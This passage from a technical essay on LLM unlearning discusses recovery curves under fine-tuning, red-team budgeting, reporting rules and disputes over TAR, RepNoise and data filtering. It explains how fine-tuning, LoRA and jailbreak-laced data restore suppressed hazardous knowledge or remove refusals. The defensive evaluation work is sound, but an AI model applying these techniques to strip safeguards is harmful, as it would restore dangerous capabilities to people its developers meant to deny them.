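| Model | Distance from original | Alignment gap | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
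| RMU | 1.3 | 0.002% | 0.644 |
| Gradient difference | 0.8 | 0.003% | 0.430 |
| NPO | 1.1 | 0.001% | 0.300 |
| Selective pruning | 120.1 | 0.269% | 0.144 |
| Chen and colleagues' pruning | 111.3 | 2.083% | 0.059 |
| Retrained reference | 3.3 | – | 0.010 |

The last row is the clearest evidence that distance from the original model doesn't reliably predict recovery. The reference model is only 3.3 units from the original, far closer than either pruned model, but it recovers least because it never learned the facts.

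The gap clearly separates pruning from the dense methods, but it predicts recovery poorly within the dense group. NPO has the smallest gap of the three but also the least recovery, when a smaller gap should go with more recovery. Over all nine dense models of this size, the published figures give a rank correlation of about +0.3, though the gaps are so small that rounding could affect it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure ranks dense methods only coarsely. Much of the −0.78 may therefore reflect the difference between pruning and the dense methods. Most of the recovery curves discussed so far come from dense methods, so the gap would explain little about why they differ.

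### What connectivity can say about a peak

A path without a barrier helps explain why suppressed knowledge returns so easily, because training can move the weights back towards their original values without first raising the loss. But such a path doesn't keep the weights there. Whether they stay nearby or keep moving depends on how well the original values already suit the relearn set.

The quadratic model shows that connectivity does not determine whether recovery peaks and then falls. Its losses are simple bowls, so the second formula gives a barrier of zero between any two points. Yet recovery peaks and falls with some relearn sets and only rises with others.

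None of these studies measured connectivity from checkpoints taken along a recovery curve. The book-title experiment would be a suitable place to start. Researchers would save one checkpoint before the peak, one at the peak and one well after it, then connect each by a straight line to the original weights and to the suppressed weights. Along each of the six lines, they would measure the loss on the target facts, the loss on the relearn set and the model's utility. They should publish the whole curve for each measurement, since the models at the two ends of a line would differ greatly on the target facts.

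Measuring recall along the straight line between the weights at peak recovery and the original weights would show how the facts came back. If recall stays high along the whole line, the model has probably returned to something close to its old solution. A drop in the middle would mean that it has found a different solution that gives the same answers.

After the fall, the line to the suppressed weights would be the most informative. Recall must improve on the line to the original weights whatever the cause, because the original model knew the facts. On the other line, the explanations predict different curves:

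| Cause of the fall | Recall between the late checkpoint and the suppressed weights | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drift towards the new task | Improves slightly at most, then drops | Level |
| Overshooting the original weights | Improves strongly partway, then drops | Level |
| Return towards the suppressed weights | Stays low | Level |
| Damage to the whole model | Stays low or improves a little | Starts low, then improves |

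These predictions come from simple cases, and a real run could combine several causes. The original model and the retrained reference would again serve as controls.

Frankle and colleagues' copying test could also show when the fall becomes inevitable. Researchers would copy the model at peak recovery and fine-tune the copies on the same relearn set in different random orders. If every copy lost the same titles and the copies stayed connected, the data would be the likely cause. If each copy lost different titles, the order of the examples would matter more, and one run's recovery curve would not reliably predict the next.

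## How should a red team spend its fine-tuning budget?

A red team attacks a system on behalf of its developer or a regulator, to find weaknesses before anyone exploits them. To test an unlearned model, the team fine-tunes it and checks whether the target facts return. Computing time is limited, so the team must decide how long each run lasts, how many settings to try and how often to test. If recovery peaks at step 40 and the team tests only at step 500, recovery may have fallen by then, and the team can mistake a weak safeguard for a strong one.

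Suppose two invented models go through the same fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of target facts that each one answers correctly.

| Step | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 30 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Model B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 25 |

Anyone with the weights could stop fine-tuning A at step 40, when it gives 60 per cent of the facts, even though A looks more than twice as resistant as B at step 500. A's recovery falls from 30 per cent at step 100 to 10 per cent at step 500, so a developer who reports only the last step could make A's safeguard look stronger by attacking it for longer.

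### Reporting rules

Published studies reduce the curve to a single number in several ways. Applied to the two models, their rules give the following results.

| Reporting rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 10 | 25 |
| Highest checkpoint | 60 | 25 |
| Highest average of three neighbouring checkpoints | 45 | 18 |
| Area under the curve, each interval between tests counted equally | 31 | 9 |
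| Area under the curve, each step counted equally | 19.5 | 17.5 |
| Average shortfall from full recovery (higher means more resistant) | 80.5 | 82.5 |

The last-step score suits a user who keeps only the final model, but it says nothing about earlier checkpoints.

Qian and colleagues report the best epoch of each run. Sondej and colleagues follow the same rule when they report the worst case for the defender over ten epochs. This maximum is the right number for an attacker who can keep every checkpoint, provided the team tests often enough. If the team had tested A only at steps 100, 200 and 500, the maximum would have been 30. Testing once per epoch therefore risks missing the peak. An epoch over the 282 biology texts that Sondej and colleagues use for relearning would take 18 steps at a batch size of 16, but an epoch over the full TOFU dataset takes 125 steps, so the first test would come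 long after a peak at step 40.

Xiao and colleagues smooth the accuracy curve before taking its maximum, as Sondej and Yang did, because some runs continue past the best epoch. They fine-tune for 100 epochs on the WMDP questions and average over windows of ten, and for dates of historical events they use 30 epochs and windows of three. Smoothing removes jumps from one epoch to the next, but it also flattens a real but brief peak. If accuracy is 50 per cent in one epoch and 30 per cent in all the others, the smoothed maximum over ten epochs is only 32 per cent. Smoothing also doesn't correct for a small test set, because the same questions are used in every epoch. The fifth of the WMDP questions held back for testing includes only about 41 on computer security and 29 on biology.

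The area under the curve takes account of the whole run. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, fine-tune for 64 steps and test after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. At each test they calculate

y(t) = (p(t) − p(0)) ÷ (p(original) − p(0))

where p(t) is the probability of the correct answers after t steps and p(original) is its value before unlearning. They then average the height of the curve over the seven intervals between tests. The first interval covers one step and the last covers 32, but both count equally, so the scores at steps 1, 2 and 4 carry three-sevenths of the weight. This rewards a safeguard that delays recovery. It can also hide a peak. A model that recovered 70 per cent of the lost probability at step 16 and nothing at any other test would score 0.10. One that recovered 10 per cent at the first step and stayed there would score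 0.09, although it would be far less useful to an attacker.

Tang and Khanna used this measure to test an addition to existing methods that pushes the model's representations of the forget set away from those of the retain set. With SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, the addition lowered the average area from 0.329 to 0.228. The reduction varied from 0.069 to 0.134 across three seeds, so the slight increase with NPO, from 0.068 to 0.077, may be noise. Their relearn set also contains 40 of the 400 forget-set questions they use to score the model. Memorising those 40 alone could account for roughly 10 per cent recovery, though the model recovered 53 per cent within 32 steps with plain SimNPO.

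Tran and Woo's relearning convergence delay, which they designed for training on the forget set itself, sums the remaining error over the whole run. If recovery peaks and then falls, every step after the peak adds to the delay and makes the model look more resistant. That is why A and B have almost equal values in the last row of the table.

The delay also depends on the optimizer. Tran and Woo designed their unlearning method to lengthen the delay under plain gradient descent. When they added it to two existing methods for image generators and fine-tuned with Adam, the delay fell from 538 to 517 for ESD and from 530 to 507 for SalUn. A red team that tried only one optimizer could easily rank these methods in the wrong order.

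No single number can replace the curve of recovery scores across fine-tuning steps. If there isn't space for the curve, the most useful details to report are the peak score, the step at which it occurred, the last score and the list of steps tested.

### The cost of taking a maximum

The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 50 per cent at every checkpoint and that the team tests it on 157 questions, as many as in Deeb and Roger's main test set. The standard error is then 4 percentage points. For n independent scores with roughly normal errors, the maximum exceeds the true value by an average of

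excess = c(n) × standard error

Here c(n) is the average highest value among n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Independent scores | c(n) | Average excess with 157 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.1 points |
| 40 | 2.16 | 8.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.0 points |

If a model's true accuracy stayed at 50 per cent, the highest of its ten scores would still average about 56 per cent. For a model guessing among four options, the highest of ten would average about 30 per cent instead of 25, so a safeguard that had removed all the knowledge would seem to have left a little behind.

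Ten checkpoints from one run have correlated errors, however, because they have similar weights and answer the same questions. An unusually easy set of questions raises all their scores together, so it doesn't make any one of them stand out. If the errors of any two scores have correlation r, the excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). It falls from 6.1 points to 3.1 at a correlation of 0.75, and to 1.9 at 0.9. The excess is also small when one checkpoint really is much better than the others, since that checkpoint would score highest without luck. Scores from runs with different settings will usually be less correlated than scores from neighbouring checkpoints, so a search over many settings needs a larger correction than a single run.

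Sondej and colleagues use test sets of 95 to 200 examples. At 50 per cent accuracy, the best of ten independent scores would be too high by 7.9 points with the smallest set and 5.4 with the largest. The actual bias in their results is probably much smaller, because they record the probability of each answer, which is less noisy than marking it right or wrong, and because their own method's scores on the biology questions are close to zero. They also tune each unlearning method over 30 trials to minimise recovery after the attack, and they list only one evaluation set per benchmark. Choosing the lowest of 30 results favours the defence, so it biases the scores in the opposite direction to choosing the attack's best score.

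The team can remove the upward bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting its score on another, because luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second. Halving the 157 questions raises the standard error from 4.0 to 5.7 points, but the team can recover most of the lost precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two results. Questions about the same fact, or the same invented author, need to go into the same half. The result may still be slightly below the true peak, because the chosen checkpoint will not always be the best one.

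Splitting the questions also models an attack more realistically. Attackers who want facts they don't know can't score checkpoints on those facts, so they have to choose a checkpoint using related facts they can check, then trust it for the rest. Taking the maximum score across checkpoints on the test questions assumes the attacker already has the answers.

### TamperBench

The largest search of this kind concerns refusals, not unlearned facts. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against nine attacks. Eight fine-tune the model on harmful or harmless text, and the ninth leaves the weights alone and adds optimised numerical vectors to the prompt. For each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, a search program ran 40 trials, varying the learning rate and its schedule, the prompt format and the run length (16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 steps). The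 ninth attack had one fixed setting because it needed seven to eight times as much computation per run.

They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests. They measured utility on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. Among the trials that reduced utility by no more than 10 per cent, they reported the one with the highest harmfulness score.

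Every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack, and the undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. In 14 of the 21 models, the most effective attack was fine-tuning on harmful examples that also contained a jailbreak (wording designed to avoid refusals). This attack averaged 0.84, against 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning of all the weights and 0.81 for LoRA. Differences this small could be partly luck, because each winning trial was chosen and reported by the same score, but luck could not plausibly produce the high scores across all 21 models.

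Allowing a 20 per cent loss of utility raised harmfulness further, especially for two of the smaller models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. With no limit, the version of Qwen3-8B that scored as most harmful under full fine-tuning had fallen from 59 to 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro. A model that damaged may comply with every request and still be of little help. In a test of factual recall, damage usually lowers the score, so a limit on utility loss matters less for finding the peak, but a team still needs to know whether the checkpoint at the peak is usable.

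Hossain and colleagues optimized their search only for harmfulness and applied the utility limit afterwards, so many trials may have tested settings that broke the model. A search that also optimized for utility might have found stronger attacks within the limit.

Noise in the utility test also matters, particularly for TAR, a defence that rehearses attacks during training. TAR's worst score was 0.12 lower than that of the undefended model. Before any attack, TAR's utility was only 18 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. A tenth of 18 per cent is less than 2 points, close to the standard error of 1.6 points on 560 questions. Chance may therefore have excluded some successful attacks on TAR, which would make it look more resistant than it is.

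Each trial tests only the final model, so it would miss a peak at step 40 of 1,024. Trying several trial lengths only partly makes up for this, because a 64-step trial may also use a different learning rate and prompt format than a longer one. The results are good evidence for searching over settings, but they cannot show whether harmfulness peaks and falls within a trial.

Hossain and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer tunes a defence against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2 per cent harmful examples. Booster is a defence that trains a model to learn less from a step of harmful fine-tuning. Tuning its settings against the weak attack cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. The same defence still allowed a harmfulness score of at least 0.82 against the full-strength LoRA search.

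### One long run or ten short ones?

Suppose the team has 2,000 training steps to spend. It could make one run of 2,000 steps, or ten runs of 200 with different settings. (The six run lengths that Hossain and colleagues allowed also add up to 2,000.) If the learning rate is constant, the first 200 steps of the long run are the same as a 200-step run, so the team is choosing between following one setting to step 2,000 and following ten settings to step 200.

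Testing also takes computing time. As a rule of thumb, the backward pass that computes gradients takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, so a training step on 16 texts takes about as much as forward passes on 48. If the questions are about as long as the training texts, and the test uses only the probability of each answer option without generating text, then testing on 157 target questions takes as much computation as about 3.3 training steps. Adding 560 utility questions raises the total to about 15 steps per test.

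| When the team tests | Tests, one long run | Scoring cost in training steps | Tests, ten short runs | Scoring cost in training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end only | 1 | 15 | 10 | 149 |
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and at the end | 12 | 179 | 90 | 1,344 |
| Every 20 steps | 100 | 1,494 | 100 | 1,494 |

Frequent testing can thus take three-quarters as much compute as the training. Most of that is spent on the utility questions, which the team doesn't need at every checkpoint. It could ask only the target questions every 20 steps, which would take 327 steps' worth of compute in total, then measure utility at the ten most interesting checkpoints for another 117 steps' worth. Giving the original model and the retrained reference the same treatment would triple the total compute, so it makes sense to run those controls only for the settings the team intends to report.

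Ten short runs with different settings will often reveal more than one long run that uses the same total compute. If a fifth of all reasonable settings would expose a weakness within 200 steps, one setting chosen at random has a 20 per cent chance of finding it and ten have an 89 per cent chance. If only one setting in 20 would expose it, the chances are 5 and 40 per cent.

The published results suggest that settings matter this much. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the learning rate alone determined whether the RMU model recovered a great deal of the suppressed knowledge or almost none. Training for longer can make up for a rate that is too low, but not for one so high that it damages the model.

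The choice of relearn set matters too. Qian and colleagues found that raw text usually restored more knowledge than multiple-choice questions. They also tried every combination of parts of the forget set, which gives six relearn sets for a forget set in three parts and 14 for one in four.

Some kinds of variety help more than others, though. In a smaller experiment with 70 trials per variant, Hossain and colleagues let the search choose between AdamW and two other optimizers. The best attacks still used AdamW and were no stronger than before. Using 3,000 harmful examples instead of 64 raised the best score from about 0.63 to 0.70.

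Attacks built around a particular defence have also done little or no better than ordinary fine-tuning with well-chosen settings. Sondej and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of how their method works, but the attack recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did, with an answer probability of 0.023 instead of 0.033 on the biology questions. Xiao and colleagues trained unlearned models to copy the original model's activations. On computer-security questions, this worked slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning after gradient ascent (58.6 per cent against 57.0), but less well against their own most resistant method (28.7 against 31.6).

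None of these studies compares one long run with several short ones using the same total compute, so how to divide a budget is a matter of judgement. A sensible compromise would be to run ten settings for 100 steps each and spend the other 1,000 steps extending two of them to step 600. One would be a run whose score is still rising, and the other a random choice from the runs that have stayed flat, because a team that extends only promising runs will miss recovery that starts late.

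### When long runs still matter

If the relearn set contains the target facts, a short run may show only the start of the recovery. In Chen and colleagues' ten-epoch experiment, the NPO model was still improving at the end. If the batch size was 32, a 200-step run would have stopped before the end of the second epoch. The number of passes through the data matters as well as the number of steps. Tang and Khanna's 64 steps amount to more than six passes, because their relearn set has only 40 examples and their batches have four. Runs that train on the target facts need the retrained reference as a control.

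Recovery could also come late even if the fine-tuning data doesn't contain the targets, because in Xiao and colleagues' theory, fine-tuning reverses unlearning slowly along low-variance directions. If it reverses 90 per cent of the change along a high-variance direction in 20 steps, it would need 2,000 steps to do the same along a direction with a tenth of the standard deviation, and a 200-step run would reverse only 21 per cent. Ten short runs at the same learning rate would miss most of this recovery. An unlearning method that deliberately works in low-variance directions, as theirs does, therefore needs at least one long test.

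Xiao and colleagues also argue that even unlimited training would not reliably reverse the change in these directions, because different texts pull the model in different ways and the effects cancel out within a batch. They estimate the ratio of signal to noise in one batch as

√(B × ρ/(1 − ρ))

where B is the batch size and ρ is the share of the variation that texts on the same topic have in common. With a batch of 16, the ratio is 12 if that share is 90 per cent and only 0.4 if it is 1 per cent. This makes late recovery less likely but does not exclude it. If every batch contained new text, the signal would add up over the run faster than the noise, and after 100 steps the ratio would have grown from 0.4 to 4. With a small relearn set that repeats, the same noise would return in every epoch, and the argument is stronger.

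The experiments support caution more than alarm. After Xiao and colleagues' most resistant method, even 100 epochs of fine-tuning raised accuracy on computer security by less than 6 points. Other studies have found slow, steady rises. In one, erased celebrities kept returning as an image generator was fine-tuned for longer. A curve that stays flat for hundreds of steps and then climbs would be more worrying, but there seems to be no published example.

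A red team can also use long runs to find out how much suppressed knowledge would be accessible in a model that a company fine-tuned for its own work, if the company deployed only the final weights. To measure this, the team has to train for as long as the company would, on similar data, and report the score at the last step alongside the peak.

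## What can a claim of tamper resistance support?

Developers often state tamper resistance as the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard survives. Readers can learn little from that number unless they also know when the developers tested the model, what data they used and how many settings they tried. Even a careful test may show only that the knowledge takes some effort to recover, not that it is gone.

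### Surviving N steps

Suppose a safeguard counts as broken if the model gives at least 20 per cent of the target facts. The invented model A from the previous section gave 30 per cent at step 100 and 10 per cent at step 500, so its safeguard would fail a test after 100 steps of fine-tuning but pass one after 500.

"Survives N steps" can therefore mean two things, where r is the threshold:

- endpoint claim: R(N) < r
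- peak claim: P(N) < r

Peak recovery can't fall as a run continues, so a model that fails a test based on peak recovery will still fail if the run is extended, though a model that passes may later fail. Passing this test at step 500 also means the model would pass in any shorter run with the same settings. If the test measures recovery only at the endpoint, a pass at step 500 applies only to that step.

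The peak claim is really about the first step at which recovery reaches the threshold:

T(r) = the smallest t for which R(t) ≥ r

The safeguard survives N steps if T(r) is greater than N. Later steps cannot change T(r), so a later fall in recovery does not restore the safeguard against someone who keeps checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, fifty checkpoints of a model with seven billion weights take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Someone who saved no checkpoints can repeat the run and stop sooner.

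The rule that P(N) never falls applies to a single run that continues. If the learning rate decays to zero by the last step, a 500-step run differs from the first half of a 1,000-step run, and the longer run may have the lower peak. The developer should then report the higher of the two peaks.

Papers still commonly report results at a fixed endpoint of fine-tuning. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), which studies how harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals, gives its main comparison at step 300 and extends only selected runs to 1,000 steps. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, instead monitors the model throughout fine-tuning.

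### TAR and its 26 attacks

The best-known step-count claim concerns Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the defence that rehearses attacks during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied it to Llama-3-8B in four stages:

1. Start with an ordinary safeguard that pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards random vectors.
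2. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. At several points in that run, measure how evenly the copy spreads its probability over possible next tokens in text on the restricted subject. An even spread means that the copy is guessing.
4. Adjust the original weights so that attacked copies would guess more, while a second loss preserves performance on the retain set.

They repeated the last three stages 750 times. The quantity they minimised was

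total loss = λ · L_resist(attack(w)) + L_retain(w)

Here attack(w) stands for the weights after the rehearsed attack, and λ sets how much resistance counts relative to ordinary performance. When the third stage instead maximised the attacker's loss, the model learned to raise that loss for only the first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered.

For biosecurity knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 26 fine-tuning attacks that varied the data, optimizer, learning rate and batch size, and ran for 500 steps by default. After the attacks, accuracy on the suppressed questions averaged 35.2 per cent, compared with 64.9 per cent for RMU and 70.5 per cent for the undefended model. However, TAR reduced accuracy on other subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent before any attack. With λ at 1 instead of 4, accuracy on other subjects was 62.5 per cent, but average accuracy on the suppressed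 questions after the attacks rose to 39.9 per cent.

Resistance also depended on which attacks were rehearsed during TAR training. An attack that combined training on the retain set with training on the forget set raised accuracy to 58.7 per cent when it had not been rehearsed. After a 64-step version was added to the rehearsals, accuracy reached only 29.7 per cent under the 500-step attack. This is good evidence that developers can patch a known weakness, but an attacker can choose an attack that nobody rehearsed.

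### The dispute over TAR

The first version of the TAR paper made the stronger claim that TAR resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on tests against 28 adversaries. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran three of these attacks for 1,000 steps in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the original code but five different random seeds. Two of the attacks had originally failed, and the third had raised accuracy to about 45 per cent. In the reruns, the best seed for each attack raised accuracy above 60 per cent, close to the undefended model's score. The original results fell within the range of the new ones, so they were real but came from too few runs.

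A few failed attempts are weak evidence that an attack will keep failing. If an attack fails in all three attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After five straight failures the upper limit is 45 per cent, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5 per cent.

Qi and colleagues also objected to averaging results across attacks. Most of the 28 adversaries were variations on the same fine-tuning run. Only two used LoRA, which both teams found could defeat TAR. Suppose two attacks restore accuracy to 70 per cent and the other 26 leave it at 25 per cent. The average is 28 per cent, which makes the defence look successful even though an attacker needs only one attack that works.

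On the model defended with TAR, the first few steps of an attack produced very large gradients, and the researchers suspected that the resulting updates wrecked the model. Starting training more gently avoided this and made recovery reliable. Fine-tuning on TAR's own retain set also restored much of the suppressed knowledge, even though that data should not have taught the model anything it had unlearned. TAR had therefore made the knowledge harder to reach without removing it.

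In the revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that results at 1,000 steps vary with the order of the data. They traced the earlier consistency to a software bug that made the test attacks reuse data orders from TAR's training. With the bug fixed, the attacker's loss still stayed flat for about 500 steps in every repeat but then varied widely, so a test that stopped at step 500 would miss the change. This pattern resembles the late-rising curve that would most worry a red team, although it tracks the attacker's training loss rather than correct answers.

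The two teams' results are compatible if each claim is limited to the conditions tested. TAR delays many full fine-tuning attacks by hundreds of steps, which earlier methods did not. The reruns by Qi and colleagues contradict the claim that TAR resists 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, and the LoRA results rule out a general claim that it resists 500.

Qi and colleagues found a similar problem to TAR's in another defence, RepNoise, whose developers had reported that it withstood fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. The original test code did not shuffle the data, so every repeat was identical. With shuffling, at two of the learning rates, the worst of five runs produced a model about as harmful as the undefended one.

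Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider evidence in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best defences withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers test them.

### Deep Ignorance

One alternative to suppressing knowledge is never to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about hazardous biology from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter rejected any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. In the final stage, a weaker version used a classifier to re-check some of the rejected documents.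 The most compute-intensive filtering they tried added less than 1 per cent to the computation.

To reduce lucky guesses, they left out 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a completion test, in which the model scores each possible answer without seeing the others. The table gives percentage accuracy before any attack. Guessing would score 25 per cent in the first two columns.

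| Training data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, completion | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weaker filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. In every test but one, the filtered models resisted better than unfiltered models with circuit breaking. The exception was an attack that altered activations directly and used multiple-choice questions.

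The comparison under harmless fine-tuning is more informative about suppression. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly removed the circuit-breaking models' protection but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The articles had little to do with biology, so the knowledge that returned must have already been in the circuit-breaking models.

The filtered model is close to a retrained reference, but not identical to one. In a check on labelled documents, the term list caught 98 per cent of those on the target subject, so a few would have remained in the training data. Only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were on that subject, so the filter also removed much harmless biology. The unfiltered model also had limited knowledge of the subject. It scored only 8 to 12 points above the filtered models, which leaves little room for a recovery curve to rise and fall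 under harmless fine-tuning.

The curves for the long attack show the mean and standard deviation of four runs, two with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA. If one run peaked at 45 per cent while the other three stood at 30, the mean would be just under 34. All four runs used the same learning rate, whereas the TAR tests covered a wider range of settings over fewer steps. Testing every 1,000 steps would miss a rise and fall as brief as the one in the 60-step book-title experiment.

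Step counts from different studies are hard to compare because the number of examples per step varies. O'Brien and colleagues list a run from an earlier study that lasted 3,000 steps with one example per step, or 3,000 examples. TAR's largest attack ran for 500 steps with up to 128 examples per step, or as many as 64,000 examples. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues used 20 times as many steps as TAR's largest but only two and a half times as many examples.

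### Why absent knowledge should give a different curve

If a model never learned the target facts, fine-tuning has no earlier suppression to reverse. The recovery curve should then depend on what the relearn set teaches:

| Relearn set | Target facts suppressed | Target facts absent |
|---|---|---|
| No target facts | May rise quickly, then level off or fall | Stays level with the reference |
| Some target facts, with the others used as the test | The others may return | The others stay level with the reference |
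| All the target facts | Rises faster than the reference | Rises at the speed of ordinary learning |

The second row assumes that the facts are independent.

A peak in recovery is informative even if the recovery later disappears. Suppose a model fine-tuned on harmless data recovers 60 per cent of the target facts, then drops to 10 per cent, level with a reference whose score never rose. The peak shows that the model had the knowledge, although the final score alone would suggest that it never did.

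The amount of data should matter more when knowledge is absent than when it is suppressed. A model with suppressed knowledge can regain many facts from a few examples, but a model without the knowledge can learn only what the examples contain or imply. Repeating 100 examples for 10,000 steps should teach such a model far less than training on thousands of different ones. Researchers could test this by holding the number of steps constant and varying the number of distinct examples.

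### Three different claims

A developer who reports that a safeguard survived an attack may want readers to conclude that the knowledge is gone, that recovering it takes substantial resources, or that the recovered model is useless, but each conclusion needs its own evidence.

To show that the knowledge is gone, a developer needs a reference model that never had it. The released model should match the reference at every checkpoint and with every relearn set, and should relearn the facts no faster. It should also pass Deeb and Roger's test, in which training on some facts must not bring back others. No finite number of failed attacks can prove the claim, since one clear exception would refute it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack than theirs might recover more from their models. Still, their filtered models are the best evidence for this claim, because they resisted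 both harmless and targeted fine-tuning.

However, Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model. Even without the knowledge, the filtered models answered questions about hazardous biology well when the prompt included a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

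The claim that recovery is costly needs a price:

cost(r) = the lowest price, over all settings tried, of first reaching recovery r

The number of training steps is a poor measure of how hard an attack is. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues ran attacks that took up to about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and they concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run several thousand more. They think good data would be the main obstacle, since the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make. But that argument applies only to knowledge the model lacks. If harmless text restores suppressed facts, the attacker needs no special data.

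A fair test of tamper resistance compares the work needed to recover the knowledge with the work needed to teach the same facts to the retrained reference. If recovery takes much less, the stored knowledge is saving the attacker work. Making an attack unreliable adds to that work but doesn't prevent recovery. An attack of 1,000 steps that succeeds one time in five takes 5,000 steps on average, plus the effort of recognising which run worked. If the first attacker shares the restored model, others can download it without repeating the attack.

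The third claim, that a recovered model is useless, requires utility scores from the checkpoint with the highest recovery. Damage at the last step is not evidence for it if recovery peaked earlier. TAR offers some support, because the attacked model also did badly on the retain set when the safeguard held. But the gentler start to training avoided the early surge in the attacker's loss, so the damage was not inevitable.

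The developer must also compare the defended model's utility with that of the undefended model. Qi and colleagues found that TAR had cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 74.4 to 4.8 per cent before any attack, and that the model often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions. Users would have these problems even if nobody attacked the model. Making a model useless also protects facts less well than skills, because a damaged model that can only list Al-Kuwaiti's book titles still reveals them.

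### What developers report

Few developers of open models have published the evidence for any of these claims. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of language models released in 2025, counting downloads up to mid-October. Six families' documentation mentioned filtering or selecting training data for safety. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests under tampering. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, and the count does not cover models released since.

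According to O'Brien and colleagues, OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports extensive fine-tuning attacks but not the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps, so readers cannot compare the attacks with other tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) also found no sign in public disclosures that developers comprehensively test open models after removing their safeguards.

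### A specimen claim

Ratings for burglar-proof safes are a precedent for limited claims. Qi and colleagues cite the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not cover other tools or longer attacks.

A claim about an unlearned model should be just as specific. The toolkit by Hossain and colleagues already requires users to declare every attack setting. The claim should also name the attacks it does not cover. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a standard, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources. Casper and colleagues add to the list of attacks pruning, merging with other models and quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision.

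Here is a specimen for an invented model that has unlearned facts about 200 fictitious authors. All the numbers are invented too.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Target facts | One book title by each of the 200 authors |
| Relearn sets | Titles by other authors; the suppressed authors' genres and birthplaces; a different title by each suppressed author; unrelated articles. No set contains a target title. |
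| Settings searched | Five learning rates, each with full fine-tuning and LoRA, and three seeds: 120 runs of 600 steps, with 16 examples per step |
| Scoring interval | Every 10 steps up to step 100, then every 50 |
| Peak recovery | 14 per cent, at step 40, with a margin of error of 5 points. The team chose the run and checkpoint on half of the authors, scored the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged. |
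| Endpoint recovery | 5 per cent, at step 600 of the same run |
| Utility | 0.58 before fine-tuning, 0.57 at the peak |
| Reference models | After the same fine-tuning, the retrained reference never exceeded 3 per cent, and the original model scored 90 per cent at step 40. |
| Not tested | Prompt attacks, changes to activations, pruning, merging and quantisation |

The developer could fairly claim that, within this search, fine-tuning recovered about 14 per cent of the target titles using data that did not include them. The results support none of the three broader claims. The peak is well above the reference's highest score, so some of the knowledge remained. Recovery took only 640 examples, and utility hardly changed.

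If the developer had published only the score at step 600, readers would have compared 5 per cent with the reference's 3 per cent. Chance could easily explain that difference of four authors, and readers might well have concluded that the knowledge was gone.
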